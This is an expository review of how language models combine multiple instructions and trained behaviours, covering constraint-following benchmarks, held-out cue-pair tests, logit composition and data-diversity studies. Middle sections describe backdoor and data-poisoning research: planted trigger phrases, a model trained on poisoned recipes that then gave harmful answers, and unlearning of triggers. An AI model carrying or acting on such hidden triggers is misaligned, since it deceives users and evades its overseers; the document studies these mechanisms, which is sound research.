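Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured both rates for 15 models with *k* from 1 to 12. Her benchmark, the Constraint Saturation Evaluation, has 36 types of constraint, and a program checks each one. She did not use a language model as the judge because it might struggle with long lists of constraints in the same way as the models being tested.

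A sample request with four constraints is for a short essay about renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, uses no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". The benchmark itself bans letters less common than "e". Other constraints require sentences in alphabetical order, or whole numbers that add up to a given total.

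Many combinations of constraints are impossible, so the program that assembles the requests rejects those with a known conflict. Nine pairs always conflict, such as sentences that get steadily longer and sentences that alternate between short and long. Other constraints conflict only at particular values. For example, six sentences of at least ten words can't fit into exactly 50 words, and no answer can include "solar" while avoiding the letter "r". The program rejected about 32% of combinations at *k* = 4, 82% at *k* = 8 and 98% at *k* = 12. The remaining requests can still be very hard, even for a person.

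Averaged over the 15 models, the per-constraint pass rate closely followed a simple formula:

per-constraint rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

Each added constraint reduces the rate to 92.2% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the formula to the results for one to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. With eight constraints, the models met 40.7% of the constraints, but only 5.7% of their answers met all eight.

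The models differ a great deal. The table gives the per-constraint rates for five of them and the value of *k* at which each one's joint rate first fell below 50%.

| Model | *k* = 1 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 8 | *k* = 12 | Joint rate below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | *k* = 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | *k* = 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | *k* = 4 |
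| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 28.0% | 12.1% | 11.6% | *k* = 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | *k* = 2 |

Twelve of the 15 models were below 50% by *k* = 3. The threshold rose quickly from *k* = 2 for GPT-5.2 to *k* = 7 for GPT-5.5, so it may not hold for models newer than GPT-5.5.

The ranking also depends on how much each model was allowed to write. Claude Opus 4.7 had a limit of 16,384 tokens, including its written reasoning, while the other models had 4,096. With the lower limit, it ranked tenth instead of second.

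Adding constraints reduced compliance with some constraints much more than with others. Models avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only constraint, and 87% of the time with eight or more. They always wrote the right number of sentences when asked for nothing else, but averaged 54% over all values of *k*. In general, each added constraint reduced compliance with constraints on the answer's structure about twice as much, relative to the original rates, as compliance with constraints on particular words and letters. Vasileva attributes this to the fact that a model has to track a sentence count throughout the answer, whereas avoiding one word takes little tracking.

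### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva describes the failures as nearly independent and the joint rate as approximately the product of the per-constraint rates. This extends the independence baseline from two conditions to eight. But 0.407 to the eighth power is about 0.08%, and the observed joint rate is 5.7%, about 75 times as high.

Part of the discrepancy comes from averaging over very different models. If we raise each model's rate at *k* = 8 to the eighth power, we get 17.1% for GPT-5.5, 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 and less than 1% for every other model. The average of the 15 results is 1.5%. The pooled calculation gives a lower figure because it averages the models' rates before raising them to the eighth power.

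Differences in difficulty between constraints do not necessarily raise the joint success rate above the square of the average rate. Suppose a pool contains two easy constraints, which a model meets 90% of the time, and two hard ones, which it meets 10% of the time. The average rate is 50%, and its square is 25%. If we draw two different constraints at random and failures are independent, the expected joint rate is only about 20%. It would be 41% if we always paired easy with easy and hard with hard.

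Varied difficulty therefore raises the joint rate only if constraints of similar difficulty tend to occur together. Rejecting incompatible combinations could cause this. However, Vasileva also predicted the joint rate from the particular constraints in each request, and the observed rate at *k* = 8 was still about 4 points higher than predicted.

(This comparison is misleading for small *k*. It gives a surplus of 26 points at *k* = 1, where there is no second constraint for the first to be correlated with. The prediction seems to use each constraint's average rate over all values of *k*, which is much too low for a constraint on its own. At *k* = 8 the problem is minor, since the overall average of 42.8% is close to the actual 40.7%.)

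Vasileva measured correlated failures with the coefficient φ, which is 0 if two constraints fail independently and 1 if they always pass or fail together. Over 601 pairs of constraints, the mean φ was +0.067, and 54% of pairs had a φ between −0.05 and +0.05. In the pairs with the highest values, both constraints depend on the same feature of the answer. For example, φ was 0.50 for "write exactly this many sentences" and "make the first letters of your sentences spell this word". If the model is asked for five sentences that spell DREAM and writes six, it fails both constraints.

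Even a correlation of 0.067 can noticeably raise the predicted joint rate, because eight constraints form 28 pairs. Suppose that some requests are harder than others for a given model, and that its success rate varies just enough to give every pair this correlation. Under a beta-binomial distribution, a standard way to model a varying success rate, the predicted joint rate rises from 1.5% to about 2.7%.

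| Calculation for *k* = 8 | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|
| Pooled rate to the eighth power | 0.08% |
| Each model's rate to the eighth power, then averaged | 1.5% |
| The same, with a correlation of 0.067 between constraints | 2.7% |
| Observed | 5.7% |

Some of the remaining three points probably come from responses in which one problem breaks several constraints. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the feasible requests they failed, and a refusal breaks most constraints. Gemini 3.1 Pro put the required tags around its final answer only 47% of the time. When the tags were missing, the program scored the entire response, and any written reasoning in it could break several constraints that the answer itself met.

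Such failures can have a very large effect. Suppose a model refuses 60% of requests, failing every constraint in those, and meets each constraint 90% of the time in the rest. Its per-constraint rate is 36%, so if the constraints were independent, it would meet all eight in 0.03% of requests. It actually meets all eight in 17%, because its successes are concentrated in the requests it attempts. Vasileva's φ for each pair is the median over the models, so behaviour confined to a few of them barely affects it.

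The product is also too low for each of the two best models. At *k* = 6, GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of constraints, which implies a joint rate of 40% if failures are independent, but its actual joint rate was at least 50%. For Claude Opus 4.7 at *k* = 5, the predicted rate was 33% and the actual rate was also at least 50%. So "nearly independent" fairly describes most pairs of constraints in a typical model, but multiplying the rates can still give a joint rate that is much too low.

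### Planning, self-correction and retries

Vasileva tried three ways to raise the joint rate, each on three models. Asking a model to plan before it wrote had no consistent effect compared with a control prompt of the same length. With the control prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro's joint rate fell below 50% at *k* = 5 instead of *k* = 3, which Vasileva attributes to a larger output limit.

Self-correction, where the model checks and revises its first answer, raised DeepSeek's joint rate by 11.5 points and GPT-5.5's by 3.7, but did not improve Claude Opus 4.7's. With self-correction, GPT-5.5's threshold rose from *k* = 7 to *k* = 8.

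In the retry test, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick each wrote five answers to every request, and a request counted as a success if any answer met all the constraints. If the attempts were independent, five of them would raise a 30% success rate to 83%, a gain of 53 points. The largest observed gains were only 22 to 24 points, although the five answers were almost always different. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from *k* = 3 to *k* = 5.

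The models therefore tended to fail the same requests repeatedly. This can happen even if the correlations between constraints are weak. If a request requires an exact number of characters, which models rarely manage, all five attempts will probably fail whether or not the model meets the other constraints.

Written reasoning may do more than a short plan. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off, on a benchmark with up to three constraints per request. Reasoning raised the joint rate from 22.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3.5 27B and from 16.0% to 28.0% for Qwen3.5 9B. It also lengthened the average response from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000. The extra length leaves room for the model to draft an answer, check it against each constraint and rewrite it, whereas a short plan contains no finished text to check.

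### More chances to fail, and harder constraints

The joint rate falls as *k* rises for two reasons. First, every added constraint is another chance to fail, even if the model stays just as reliable on each one. Second, there is a *load effect*, where the model becomes less reliable on each constraint because of the others.

GPT-5.5 met 98.4% of constraints that appeared alone and 80.2% of constraints at *k* = 8. If failures were independent, it would meet all eight constraints 88% of the time at the first rate and 17% of the time at the second. Most of the predicted decline in the joint rate therefore comes from the load effect rather than from the extra chances to fail.

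A load effect could also appear if requests with more constraints happened to contain harder ones. Vasileva checked this by comparing how often models met the same constraints when each was given alone, and found no significant difference in difficulty between the values of *k*.

Xu, Chen and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern. In their benchmark, a user talks to the model for four to ten turns and introduces between one and three format constraints along the way, all of which the final answer must meet. These are the average results for 14 models:

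| Number of constraints | Per-constraint pass rate | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| 2 | 40.1% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 37.6% | 12.5% |

The per-constraint rate was higher with two or three constraints than with one, so the fall in the joint rate from 33.4% to 12.5% comes from having more constraints to satisfy. Under Vasileva's formula, the per-constraint rate would fall by 15% between one constraint and three. The joint rate was again higher than independence predicts, by 3.0 points with two constraints and 6.0 with three. Xu, Chen and colleagues attribute this to tasks in which every constraint is hard to satisfy.

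How they chose tasks may have hidden a load effect. They kept a task only if the model that generated it (GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6) met every constraint in at least one of up to eight attempts. A task with three hard constraints was less likely to be kept than a task with one, so the combinations that were kept may contain easier constraints. This could explain why the per-constraint rate rose from one constraint to two.

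They also tested semantic instructions, such as keeping a persona or writing for a particular audience, using language models as judges. These instructions are more like "answer in French verse" than an exact word count is. Models met 90.6% of them, and the rate stayed between 84% and 93% for tasks with anywhere from a few to twenty instructions. The share of tasks in which models met every instruction fell from 75.7% for tasks with one to three instructions to 28.3% for those with fifteen or more. For this kind of instruction, the extra chances to fail seem to matter much more than the load effect.

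The load effect can differ between constraints, even within one benchmark. In *VCIFBench*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) tested ten models on questions about short videos, with constraints on the content and form of the answer. Models wrote the right number of sentences 90% of the time in requests with at most three constraints, and 70% of the time in those with six or more. But they left out forbidden content more often when there were more constraints, with the rate rising from 35% to 53% between the same two groups. The task and the other constraints also varied between these requests, so we can't attribute either change to the number of constraints alone.

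*Instruction Capacity* (2026) makes a similar objection to existing benchmarks in general, that as the number of instructions rises, the mix of instructions and the difficulty of the task often change too. Vasileva's test of difficulty partly answers this objection by showing that the individual constraints were about equally hard on their own. Meeting them together may still be harder, since each new constraint rules out some answers that would have satisfied the others. For example, avoiding repeated words is much harder if the answer also has to be long and avoid a common letter.

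The number of constraints a model can handle evidently depends on what they require, so a fixed limit seems unlikely. Vasileva concludes that models stop following instructions reliably beyond five or six constraints, and compares this with estimates of human working memory, though she does not claim a shared mechanism. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with simpler constraints, in which Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to include between 10 and 500 keywords in their answers. The strongest models' performance stayed stable up to a certain number of keywords and then fell more sharply.

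### What a low joint rate implies about reuse

Each added instruction gives a model another chance to fail, so a lower rate of following all of them is not by itself evidence against reusable representations. Suppose a model has one state for each of eight instructions, and each state has exactly the same effect in every request. If the model follows each instruction 70% of the time and the failures are independent, it will follow all eight in 5.8% of its answers. That is almost the same as the rate Vasileva observed, even though the hypothetical model reuses its states perfectly.

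Failed answers often contain clear signs that the model was following the instruction it broke. In one conversation that Xu, Chen and colleagues reproduce, each sentence of a poem had to begin with the last word of the sentence before. Claude Opus 4.6 did this correctly twice, but it failed because it also began a sentence with "Sea-light" after one ending in "sea". In the video benchmark, about three quarters of GPT-5.4's failed answers broke exactly one constraint. A joint score treats these answers the same as answers that ignore every instruction.

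The load effect is more relevant because a reusable state should have the same effect in every combination. If a rate falls when we add unrelated instructions, the state's effect may have changed, for example because the states for different instructions interfere with one another. But the rate could also fall while the state for each instruction stays the same, because the model runs out of tokens, refuses the request, miscounts its sentences, or faces a task with far fewer acceptable answers.

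Vasileva argues from the low values of φ that interference between pairs of constraints is not the cause, but φ only measures whether two constraints tend to fail in the same answers. Suppose a model meets each of two constraints 90% of the time when it appears alone, but only 60% of the time when they appear together. Out of 100 answers, 36 might meet both, 24 only the first, 24 only the second, and 16 neither. φ is then exactly 0, even though each constraint makes the other harder to meet.

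We would test for this kind of interference by measuring how often the model satisfies one constraint alongside a particular second constraint, then replacing the second constraint with a different one and measuring again. If adding an instruction that requires nothing new also lowered the pass rate, the longer list would be a more likely cause than a conflict between requirements.

A high joint rate would not establish reuse either. GPT-5.5 can't have memorised an answer for every combination, since there are about 30 million ways to choose eight constraints from 36. But a model might add up separate contributions from the constraints, revise a draft until it passes, or find a trick. For example, one constraint in Vasileva's benchmark requires the sentence lengths to read the same forwards and backwards. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted seven sentences, counted the words, made corrections and still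 missed by one word in two places. Llama 3.1 405B passed by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end.

Only a model's developers could know which of these constraints appeared together in its training data, so we can't tell which combinations were new to it.

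## Behaviours trained under separate conditions and tested together

An experimenter who invents the conditions can be sure that they never appeared together in the model's training data. Suppose we fine-tune a model to answer in French when a request contains the made-up word "velmar", and in capital letters when it contains the made-up word "tosk". Some training requests contain one of these words, others contain neither, and none contain both. We then give the model a request that contains both.

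| | Without "tosk" | With "tosk" |
|---|---|---|
| Without "velmar" | Ordinary English (train) | English in capitals (train) |
| With "velmar" | Ordinary French (train) | French in capitals (test) |

Language and letter case suit this test because almost any sentence can be written in French capitals, and a program can check each property separately. The model has probably seen French in capitals during pretraining, for example in headlines, but that isn't a problem because only the pair of cues has to be new. We also want to check that the model can write French in capitals, which we can do by asking for it explicitly.

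This test has the same two problems as the grid of languages and styles. The model may learn that "velmar" means "French in ordinary lettering", just as it could confuse "French" with "French prose", and it has never had to obey two cues at once. We can reduce both problems by adding a third cue, such as "brin" for verse, and training on "velmar brin" and "tosk brin". These pairs give the model some evidence that cues combine, and we still hold out "velmar tosk".

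### Four kinds of result

Suppose each cue works 95% of the time by itself, which gives an independence baseline of about 90%. If roughly 90% of the answers to prompts with both cues are in French and in capital letters, each cue still works when the other is present. A model with reusable states would produce this result, but so would one that merely adds a contribution from each cue to its output scores.

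One behaviour may dominate instead, with 93% of the answers in French and only 5% in capitals. We should then swap the order of the cues. If the model always follows the later cue, the cue's position is probably the cause. If French dominates in both orders, the two cues may compete for some component that both use, or the model may have learned the narrow rule about ordinary lettering.

The model may also do neither and answer in ordinary English. Perhaps it learned to recognise each cue only in contexts like those in training. To check, we can replace "tosk" with a meaningless word that had no role in training. If "velmar" still has no effect, the failure has nothing to do with capitals.

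The last possibility is a blend, such as a sentence of normally capitalised French followed by a sentence of English in capitals. Both cues then have some effect, but on different parts of the answer. Average scores can suggest a blend where there is none. If half the answers are in normally capitalised French and half are in English capitals, each behaviour scores 50%, although no answer mixes them.

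When the model fails with both cues together, it also helps to test "tosk", the cue for capitals, with a request written in French, which would normally get a French answer. If the model replies in French, all in capitals, the difficulty comes from having two trained cues in one prompt, not from capitalising French text.

### Four trained behaviours in Backdoor4Good

Security researchers call a trained cue of this kind a *trigger*, and the hidden behaviour a *backdoor*, because an attacker could plant one by tampering with a model's training data. *Backdoor4Good* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses backdoors for useful behaviours. Its triggers are tags in the system prompt, the instructions an operator places before the user's message. One tag makes the model refuse harmful requests, one makes it open with a friendly sentence, and one makes it name its supposed makers. A fourth, used for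 access control, makes it print "MED_ACCESS: GRANTED" and then answer a medical question.

When Li and colleagues trained one behaviour at a time, the triggers worked in at least 94% of tests on all four models, except for access control on Gemma 2 9B, which reached 82%. They then put all four behaviours into one model. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B kept all four almost intact, but access control became much less reliable on Gemma. They conclude that such behaviours are "not fully compositional" and that stronger ones, such as refusal, can override weaker ones.

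The paper doesn't make clear whether any prompt contained more than one trigger. It describes all the triggers as "enabled" and the behaviours as tested "in the presence of other triggers", which could mean four tags in one system prompt, or one tag at a time in a model that had learned all four. It shows no prompt with two tags and doesn't report how often two behaviours occurred in the same answer. If the tags appeared one at a time, Gemma's loss would only show that it had trouble learning four behaviours together, and access control was already its weakest behaviour.

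The behaviours are also a poor choice for a joint test. A refusal rules out a medical answer, and two of the behaviours each require the reply to start with their own text. We also can't use the separate rates to set limits on the joint rate, because the behaviours were designed for different kinds of question. So we can't estimate from these results how often a model produces both behaviours when given two triggers at once.

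### Removing one behaviour to see which others go with it

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, used behaviours much better suited to the joint test. They gave language models eight triggers, each made of three uncommon words. "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", for example, switches the output to French. The others produce German, capitals, lower case, positive sentiment, negative sentiment, and the fixed sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE". Language, case and sentiment behaviours can apply to the same output, which makes 12 pairs and 8 triples possible. But Bouger and colleagues tested each trigger only by itself, because they wanted to know how removing one behaviour affects the others.

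To remove a behaviour, the researchers trained the model to ignore its trigger, using 20 more steps on web text in which 1% of the passages contained the trigger followed by the passage's normal continuation. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing German or either of the case behaviours also suppressed French, although the removal data never contained the French trigger. Removing "MY NAME IS BOB" left French almost unchanged. Similar training on text without triggers did not suppress French, so the model wasn't simply forgetting. The two fixed sentences mostly survived the removal of other kinds of behaviour.

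The obvious explanation is that language and case share some mechanisms. As evidence, the paper compares how much each removal changes the activations in every attention head and every small per-position network when the prompt contains a given trigger. If removing German and removing French change the activations for the French trigger by similar amounts in similar places, removing German tends to remove French as well. The average rank correlation between this measure and the surviving success rate was 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B.

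I put limited weight on that correlation. Two models that have stopped responding to the French trigger will probably have similar activations, whatever made them stop. The measure also records how far each activation moved but not in which direction, so two removals can look alike while changing different things.

Bouger and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, which is that the triggers all have the same form. A model trained to ignore one run of three strange words may start to ignore others. This can't easily explain why the fixed sentences usually survived, unless they were harder to suppress.

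If language and case do share components, two triggers in a joint test might compete for a shared component, so that one behaviour dominates. Or the component might only register that a trigger has occurred, and serve both behaviours at once. We could test this by comparing French with capitals, where removing one behaviour strongly affected the other, and French with positive sentiment, where removing the sentiment behaviour affected French much less. If the triggers compete, the first pair should fall further below its baseline.

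### Whether a trigger uses the model's existing state for French

If a model has a reusable internal state for French, that state should occur whether a trained trigger or ordinary French text prompts the model to produce French. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for this kind of shared state in Gaperon, a family of models whose developers planted Latin triggers during pretraining. One three-word phrase switches the output from English to French, and another switches it to German.

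Attention in each layer consists of several *heads*, which gather information in parallel. Lasnier and colleagues used activation patching to find the ten most influential heads in each of two comparisons. One was between the real trigger and fake Latin phrases, and the other was between a passage in the target language and the same passage in English. They measured the overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the overlap was 0.33 for French (five shared heads out of ten) and 0.43 for German (six). Across three model sizes it ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, while chance would give less than 0.01.

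So the trigger and ordinary text set the output language through some of the same heads. But the same head can carry different information in each case. The average outputs of the most strongly shared head under a trigger and under ordinary text had cosine similarities from 0.13 (nearly unrelated) to 0.80 (quite close). Disabling the shared heads made German continuations harder to predict, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. The paper suggests that French is almost a default for models trained on so much of it.

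Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the effect of the three-word French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. The effect gathers at the last token of the prompt in layers 3 to 7, and corrupting that token's activation at any later layer stops the switch to French. But linear probes trained to tell French sentences from English ones classify this activation as English through most of the middle and later layers, and as French only at the very end. The final layer accounts for most of the increase in the scores of French words. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the model carries the trigger's signal in a form unlike its usual representation of French.

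The probes may have detected the language of the text so far rather than the language of the text to come, because they were trained on ordinary French and English sentences, in which the two are the same. A triggered prompt is still mostly English, so "English" may be the right classification of the text so far. The paper also found no stable French direction in layers 16 to 29 with which to compare the trigger's signal. Its evidence that the signal passes through the last token is stronger than its evidence that the signal takes an unusual form there.

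The two studies are compatible. The shared French heads that Lasnier and colleagues single out are in layers 27 and 30, so the signal could travel separately and reach the components used for ordinary French only in the late layers. A capitals behaviour that works on ordinary French might then fail on triggered French if it depends on an earlier state.

A model may also learn a broader condition than the cue in its training data. The French trigger worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible orders of its words, and 70% of the time in the sixth. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a model on poisonous fish recipes mixed with harmless recipes for other dishes. The model then gave some harmful answers to questions about fishing trips and the maritime industry. Before testing two cues together, we should therefore check how often each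 one triggers the other's behaviour.

### One behaviour that brings out another

Associations between the behaviours themselves can have a similar effect. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about a fictional character who loves owls and acacia trees, and on other documents that linked a love of acacia trees to a preference for the city of Gumi. An automated check of the whole training set found no documents that linked a love of owls to a preference for Gumi.

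The documents alone did not make the model express any of the three preferences. Hahm and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions and answers in which its favourite animal was the owl. When asked about cities, it named Gumi in 100% of its answers. The same fine-tuning without the documents produced neither B nor C. In two other sets of linked behaviours, the model showed C at rates of 71% and 64%.

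This is a chain of associations, like going from a book to its author to the author's birth year. The instructions for writing the documents presented the links as rules, such as that anyone whose favourite tree is the acacia prefers Gumi to other cities. A model that takes on A can therefore get to B and then C.

The experiment doesn't test whether the model can carry out A and C together. The questions about animals, trees and cities are separate, so an answer about Gumi need not mention owls. In the "velmar tosk" test, by contrast, every word of the answer has to be both French and in capitals. The fine-tuning also made the preferences general habits, so the model never has to respond to a cue for A and a cue for C at once.

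Another difference is that associations can run in only one direction. One of the characters, Ducky, explains science in the style of a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. A model fine-tuned on the duck style also discouraged friendships, but a model fine-tuned on discouraging friendships used the duck style in 0% of its answers. The second model's training answers were in plain prose, which may have taught it to avoid the style.

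The links also worked without the extra fine-tuning. Hahm and colleagues added a steering vector for A to the document-trained model, trying many combinations of layer and strength. The highest rate of B was 60% to 90% of answers, depending on the character, and was still 60% to 80% after they removed the part of the vector that pointed in B's direction. These are only the best results, but they suggest that B did not appear only because the vectors for A and B were similar. In a joint test, a link like this could produce both behaviours from one cue, which would look like successful combination if we never tested the cues separately.

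### Adding the outputs of separate models

Two behaviours can also be combined without any shared internal state. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, start with a base model and two specialists, and combine their predictions for each next token:

log *p*(combined) = log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ − log *p*(base) + a constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the simplest experiment, the base model copies a string of letters, the first specialist changes every A to K, and the second changes every M to B. Given MAT, the combined model should write BKT. At the letter A, the second specialist and the base model both predict A, so their terms cancel, leaving the first specialist's prediction of K. The combined model got every unseen string right.

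Their theorem guarantees this result under an independence condition. The output positions must divide into separate sets, one for each specialist and one for the base model. Outside its own set, a specialist must predict exactly what the base model predicts, and the tokens in different sets must be statistically independent. The combined model then follows each specialist on its own set and the base model everywhere else.

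French and capitals break this condition because both affect every word. But Kumar and colleagues also prove a version in which the separate sets can be features of the output instead of positions. For example, suppose the next word is "water" or "eau", in lowercase or capitals. The base model chooses English 90% of the time and, independently, lowercase 90% of the time. One specialist reverses only the language odds, and the other reverses only the case odds.

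| Next word | Base | French specialist | Capitals specialist | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| eau | 9% | 81% | 1% | 9% |
| WATER | 9% | 1% | 81% | 9% |
| EAU | 1% | 9% | 9% | 81% |

The combined model gives "EAU" the highest probability, though neither specialist does. This result depends on the small probabilities that each specialist gives to its less likely words. Suppose each specialist gives "EAU" only 1% and the other 8 points go to its most likely word. The combined model then produces "eau" 45% of the time, "WATER" 45% and "EAU" 5%. A French specialist that has learned to avoid capitals can therefore make the combination fail, even if its own French is excellent.

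Kumar and colleagues also combined a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist, both based on Gemma 2 2B. On the coding benchmark HumanEval+, the combination scored 30.5%, compared with 24.4% for the coding specialist. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, it scored 41.2%, compared with 50.2% for the mathematics specialist. Each benchmark mainly tests one skill, so these scores show that the combination retains both skills, but not that it can use them together. With more than two specialists, the output became much worse, perhaps because the models differed in when they would stop.

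The same formula gives a comparison for a single model trained on "velmar" and "tosk". We can record its next-token scores with "velmar" alone, with "tosk" alone and with neither, then add the first two and subtract the third. If the result closely matches its scores when both cues are present, addition is enough to explain the model's success. If the model writes French capitals where the summed scores would not produce them, some part of it must be taking both cues into account.

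## How training data, scale and training method change the result

For the test with "velmar" and "tosk", we suggested adding a third cue, "brin", so that the model would be trained on some combinations of cues before being tested on the held-out pair. Several studies have measured how much training on such combinations helps. Some changed the training data and kept the test fixed, while others changed how the model learns from the data.

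### More kinds of phrase in COGS

Transformers trained on COGS do much better with new words than with new structures, such as "on the plate" modifying a subject instead of an object. Moisio and colleagues suspected that the data were responsible. COGS has about 400 nouns but only three kinds of noun phrase: names, simple phrases such as "a cat", and phrases with a preposition, such as "a cat on a mat". The data therefore contain hundreds of nouns used in the same way, but very little evidence that different kinds of noun phrase are also interchangeable.

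Moisio and colleagues use *type diversity* to mean the number of different ways to build a phrase of a given type. "A cat" and "the dog" count as one way because the same rule builds both. The team added new kinds of phrase to the training data step by step and trained 12 small transformers at each step. A phrase such as "the cake on the table" never appeared as a subject in training.

| Training data (each row keeps the additions above it) | Accuracy when "on the table" modifies a subject |
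|---|---|
| Original structures, with 60% more sentences | 1.7% |
| "A dog eating a bone", as a subject only | 6.2% |
| The same kind of phrase as an object too | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses, such as "a mouse that walked" | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| New verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The first row shows that adding more sentences of the old kinds doesn't help. The new tenses are a useful comparison because they add variety to verbs but not to noun phrases. They raised the score by four points, which is well within the variation between training runs. With relative clauses added, the standard deviation between runs was 18 points, so two transformers trained on the same data could get very different scores.

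In our grid, the prepositional phrase corresponds to verse, which appears in the training data only in English. Adding letters and recipes in both languages gives the model evidence that styles carry over from one language to the other. If we add letters only in French, the model can learn that French allows another style, but the data doesn't connect that style with the English ones. Moisio and colleagues found the same difference in a preliminary experiment. Phrases like "a dog eating a bone" raised accuracy from zero to 32% when they appeared as both subjects and objects, but only to 0.2% when they appeared just as subjects.

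The last row of the table is weaker evidence than the others, because part of the final gain may come from how closely the invented phrases resemble prepositional phrases. For example, "the dog a2 a deck" has the same word order as "the dog on a deck", and their logical forms differ mainly in a label. With natural phrases alone, accuracy reached about 70%.

Moisio and colleagues then made 120 variants of SCAN, in which they held out a verb ("jump"), a phrase pattern ("opposite") and a template that puts three phrases in a particular order. Each held-out item appeared in only one very short training command. Accuracy was 0% to 3% when training included few other items of the same type, and rose to 60% to 90% when it included many. The rise was similar for the verb and the two structures, which is their best evidence that new structures are not inherently harder for transformers than new words.

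If the amount of data is fixed, more variety can lower accuracy because the model sees fewer examples of each kind. With 90 extra verbs in training, adding 90 phrase patterns lowered accuracy on "jump" from 93% to 76%.

These experiments also show that a higher compound divergence, the measure Keysers and colleagues proposed, doesn't always mean a harder test. Adding new kinds of phrase made the training data less like the test data and so raised divergence, but accuracy also rose. Divergence can be high because the test contains many unfamiliar combinations, which makes it harder, or because the training data contain many combinations the test doesn't use, which has no such effect.

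On SLOG, the added phrases and a simpler output format raised average accuracy from 27.7% to 47.7%. Accuracy on clauses nested three deep in mid-sentence rose from near zero to about 80%. The training data skip this depth but include deeper nesting. Accuracy on relative clauses in subjects reached only 1.8%. Moisio and colleagues left out the tests with deeper nesting than in training because the logical forms in those tests use variable names that never occur in training, so a small model trained from scratch can't learn to produce them. The two nesting tests in COGS have the same problem, so zero accuracy on them is weak evidence about whether a transformer can nest phrases.

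Researchers disagree about whether such tests are fair. Geiger and colleagues argued in 2019 that a training set should show each operation with every kind of input it will have to handle. None of the structural tests in COGS meets that standard. Moisio and colleagues reply that people easily understand sentences whose subjects have a structure they have never encountered. But people have also heard an enormous variety of noun phrases, so the comparison supports richer training data more clearly than the original test.

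### More combinations and larger networks

How many combinations does a network need to train on? To find out, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, used artificial tasks built from a stock of modules, where each module is a table of weights. A task selects a few modules and adds them together to make a small network, which turns an input *x* into an output *y*:

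*y* = Ω ReLU(Σₖ *z*ₖ Θₖ *x*)

Θₖ is the table for module *k*, *z*ₖ is how strongly the task uses it, and Ω is a set of output weights that all tasks share. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a model can't get the right output by adding up what each module would produce alone. Suppose one module contributes 3 to a unit and another contributes −2. Separately they give 3 and 0, which add up to 3, but together they give 1.

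The network being trained receives *x* and a description of the task, and has to produce *y*. Each task uses one to three of the 16 modules, which gives 696 possible selections. Most of the trained networks were multilayer perceptrons, plain networks without attention, like the small ones inside each transformer layer.

Networks performed better on held-out selections when they were trained on more tasks and, given enough tasks, when they were larger. With 16 modules, the networks accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the correct outputs on held-out tasks. The number of training tasks a network needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. A small transformer needed fewer tasks than the perceptrons.

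A larger network can also memorise more, so it isn't obvious that size should help. Redhardt and colleagues point out that memorising every task needs capacity that grows with the number of combinations. They prove that a network can approximate all the tasks using units that grow in number only in proportion to the number of modules. The general solution therefore needs much less capacity when there are many modules, but they acknowledge that the proof does not show that training will find it.

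Scale helped only when the training tasks covered the modules well. In three situations, held-out performance suffered:

- **A module was missing.** This is like removing the whole French row from our grid.
- **The modules formed two groups that never mixed.** Suppose English and French appear only with prose and verse, and German and Spanish only with letters and dialogue. The model has trained on every language and every style, but nothing in the data determines how French dialogue should look. In the artificial tasks, two different sets of modules can produce identical training data and still disagree on mixed tasks.
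- **A few modules were rare.** Each rare module generally occurred in only one training combination, as when a model sees French only as prose. A network can memorise one such case cheaply.

Making a few modules especially common did no harm, so the problem with an unbalanced training set seems to be that some parts are too rare, rather than the imbalance itself.

Redhardt and colleagues also trained linear probes on the networks' activations from training tasks to recover how strongly each module was in use, then tested the probes on held-out combinations. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the probe did no better than always guessing the average. In the main experiment, where they described tasks in six ways, the scores ranged from 0.90 to 0.99.

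The most informative case is when the description consisted of example inputs and outputs. A linear probe scored −0.23 on the description but 0.90 on the third layer. The network had evidently inferred the modules from the examples and represented them in a form that a linear probe could read in new combinations. This is close to our second requirement for reuse, that a state keeps its form across combinations.

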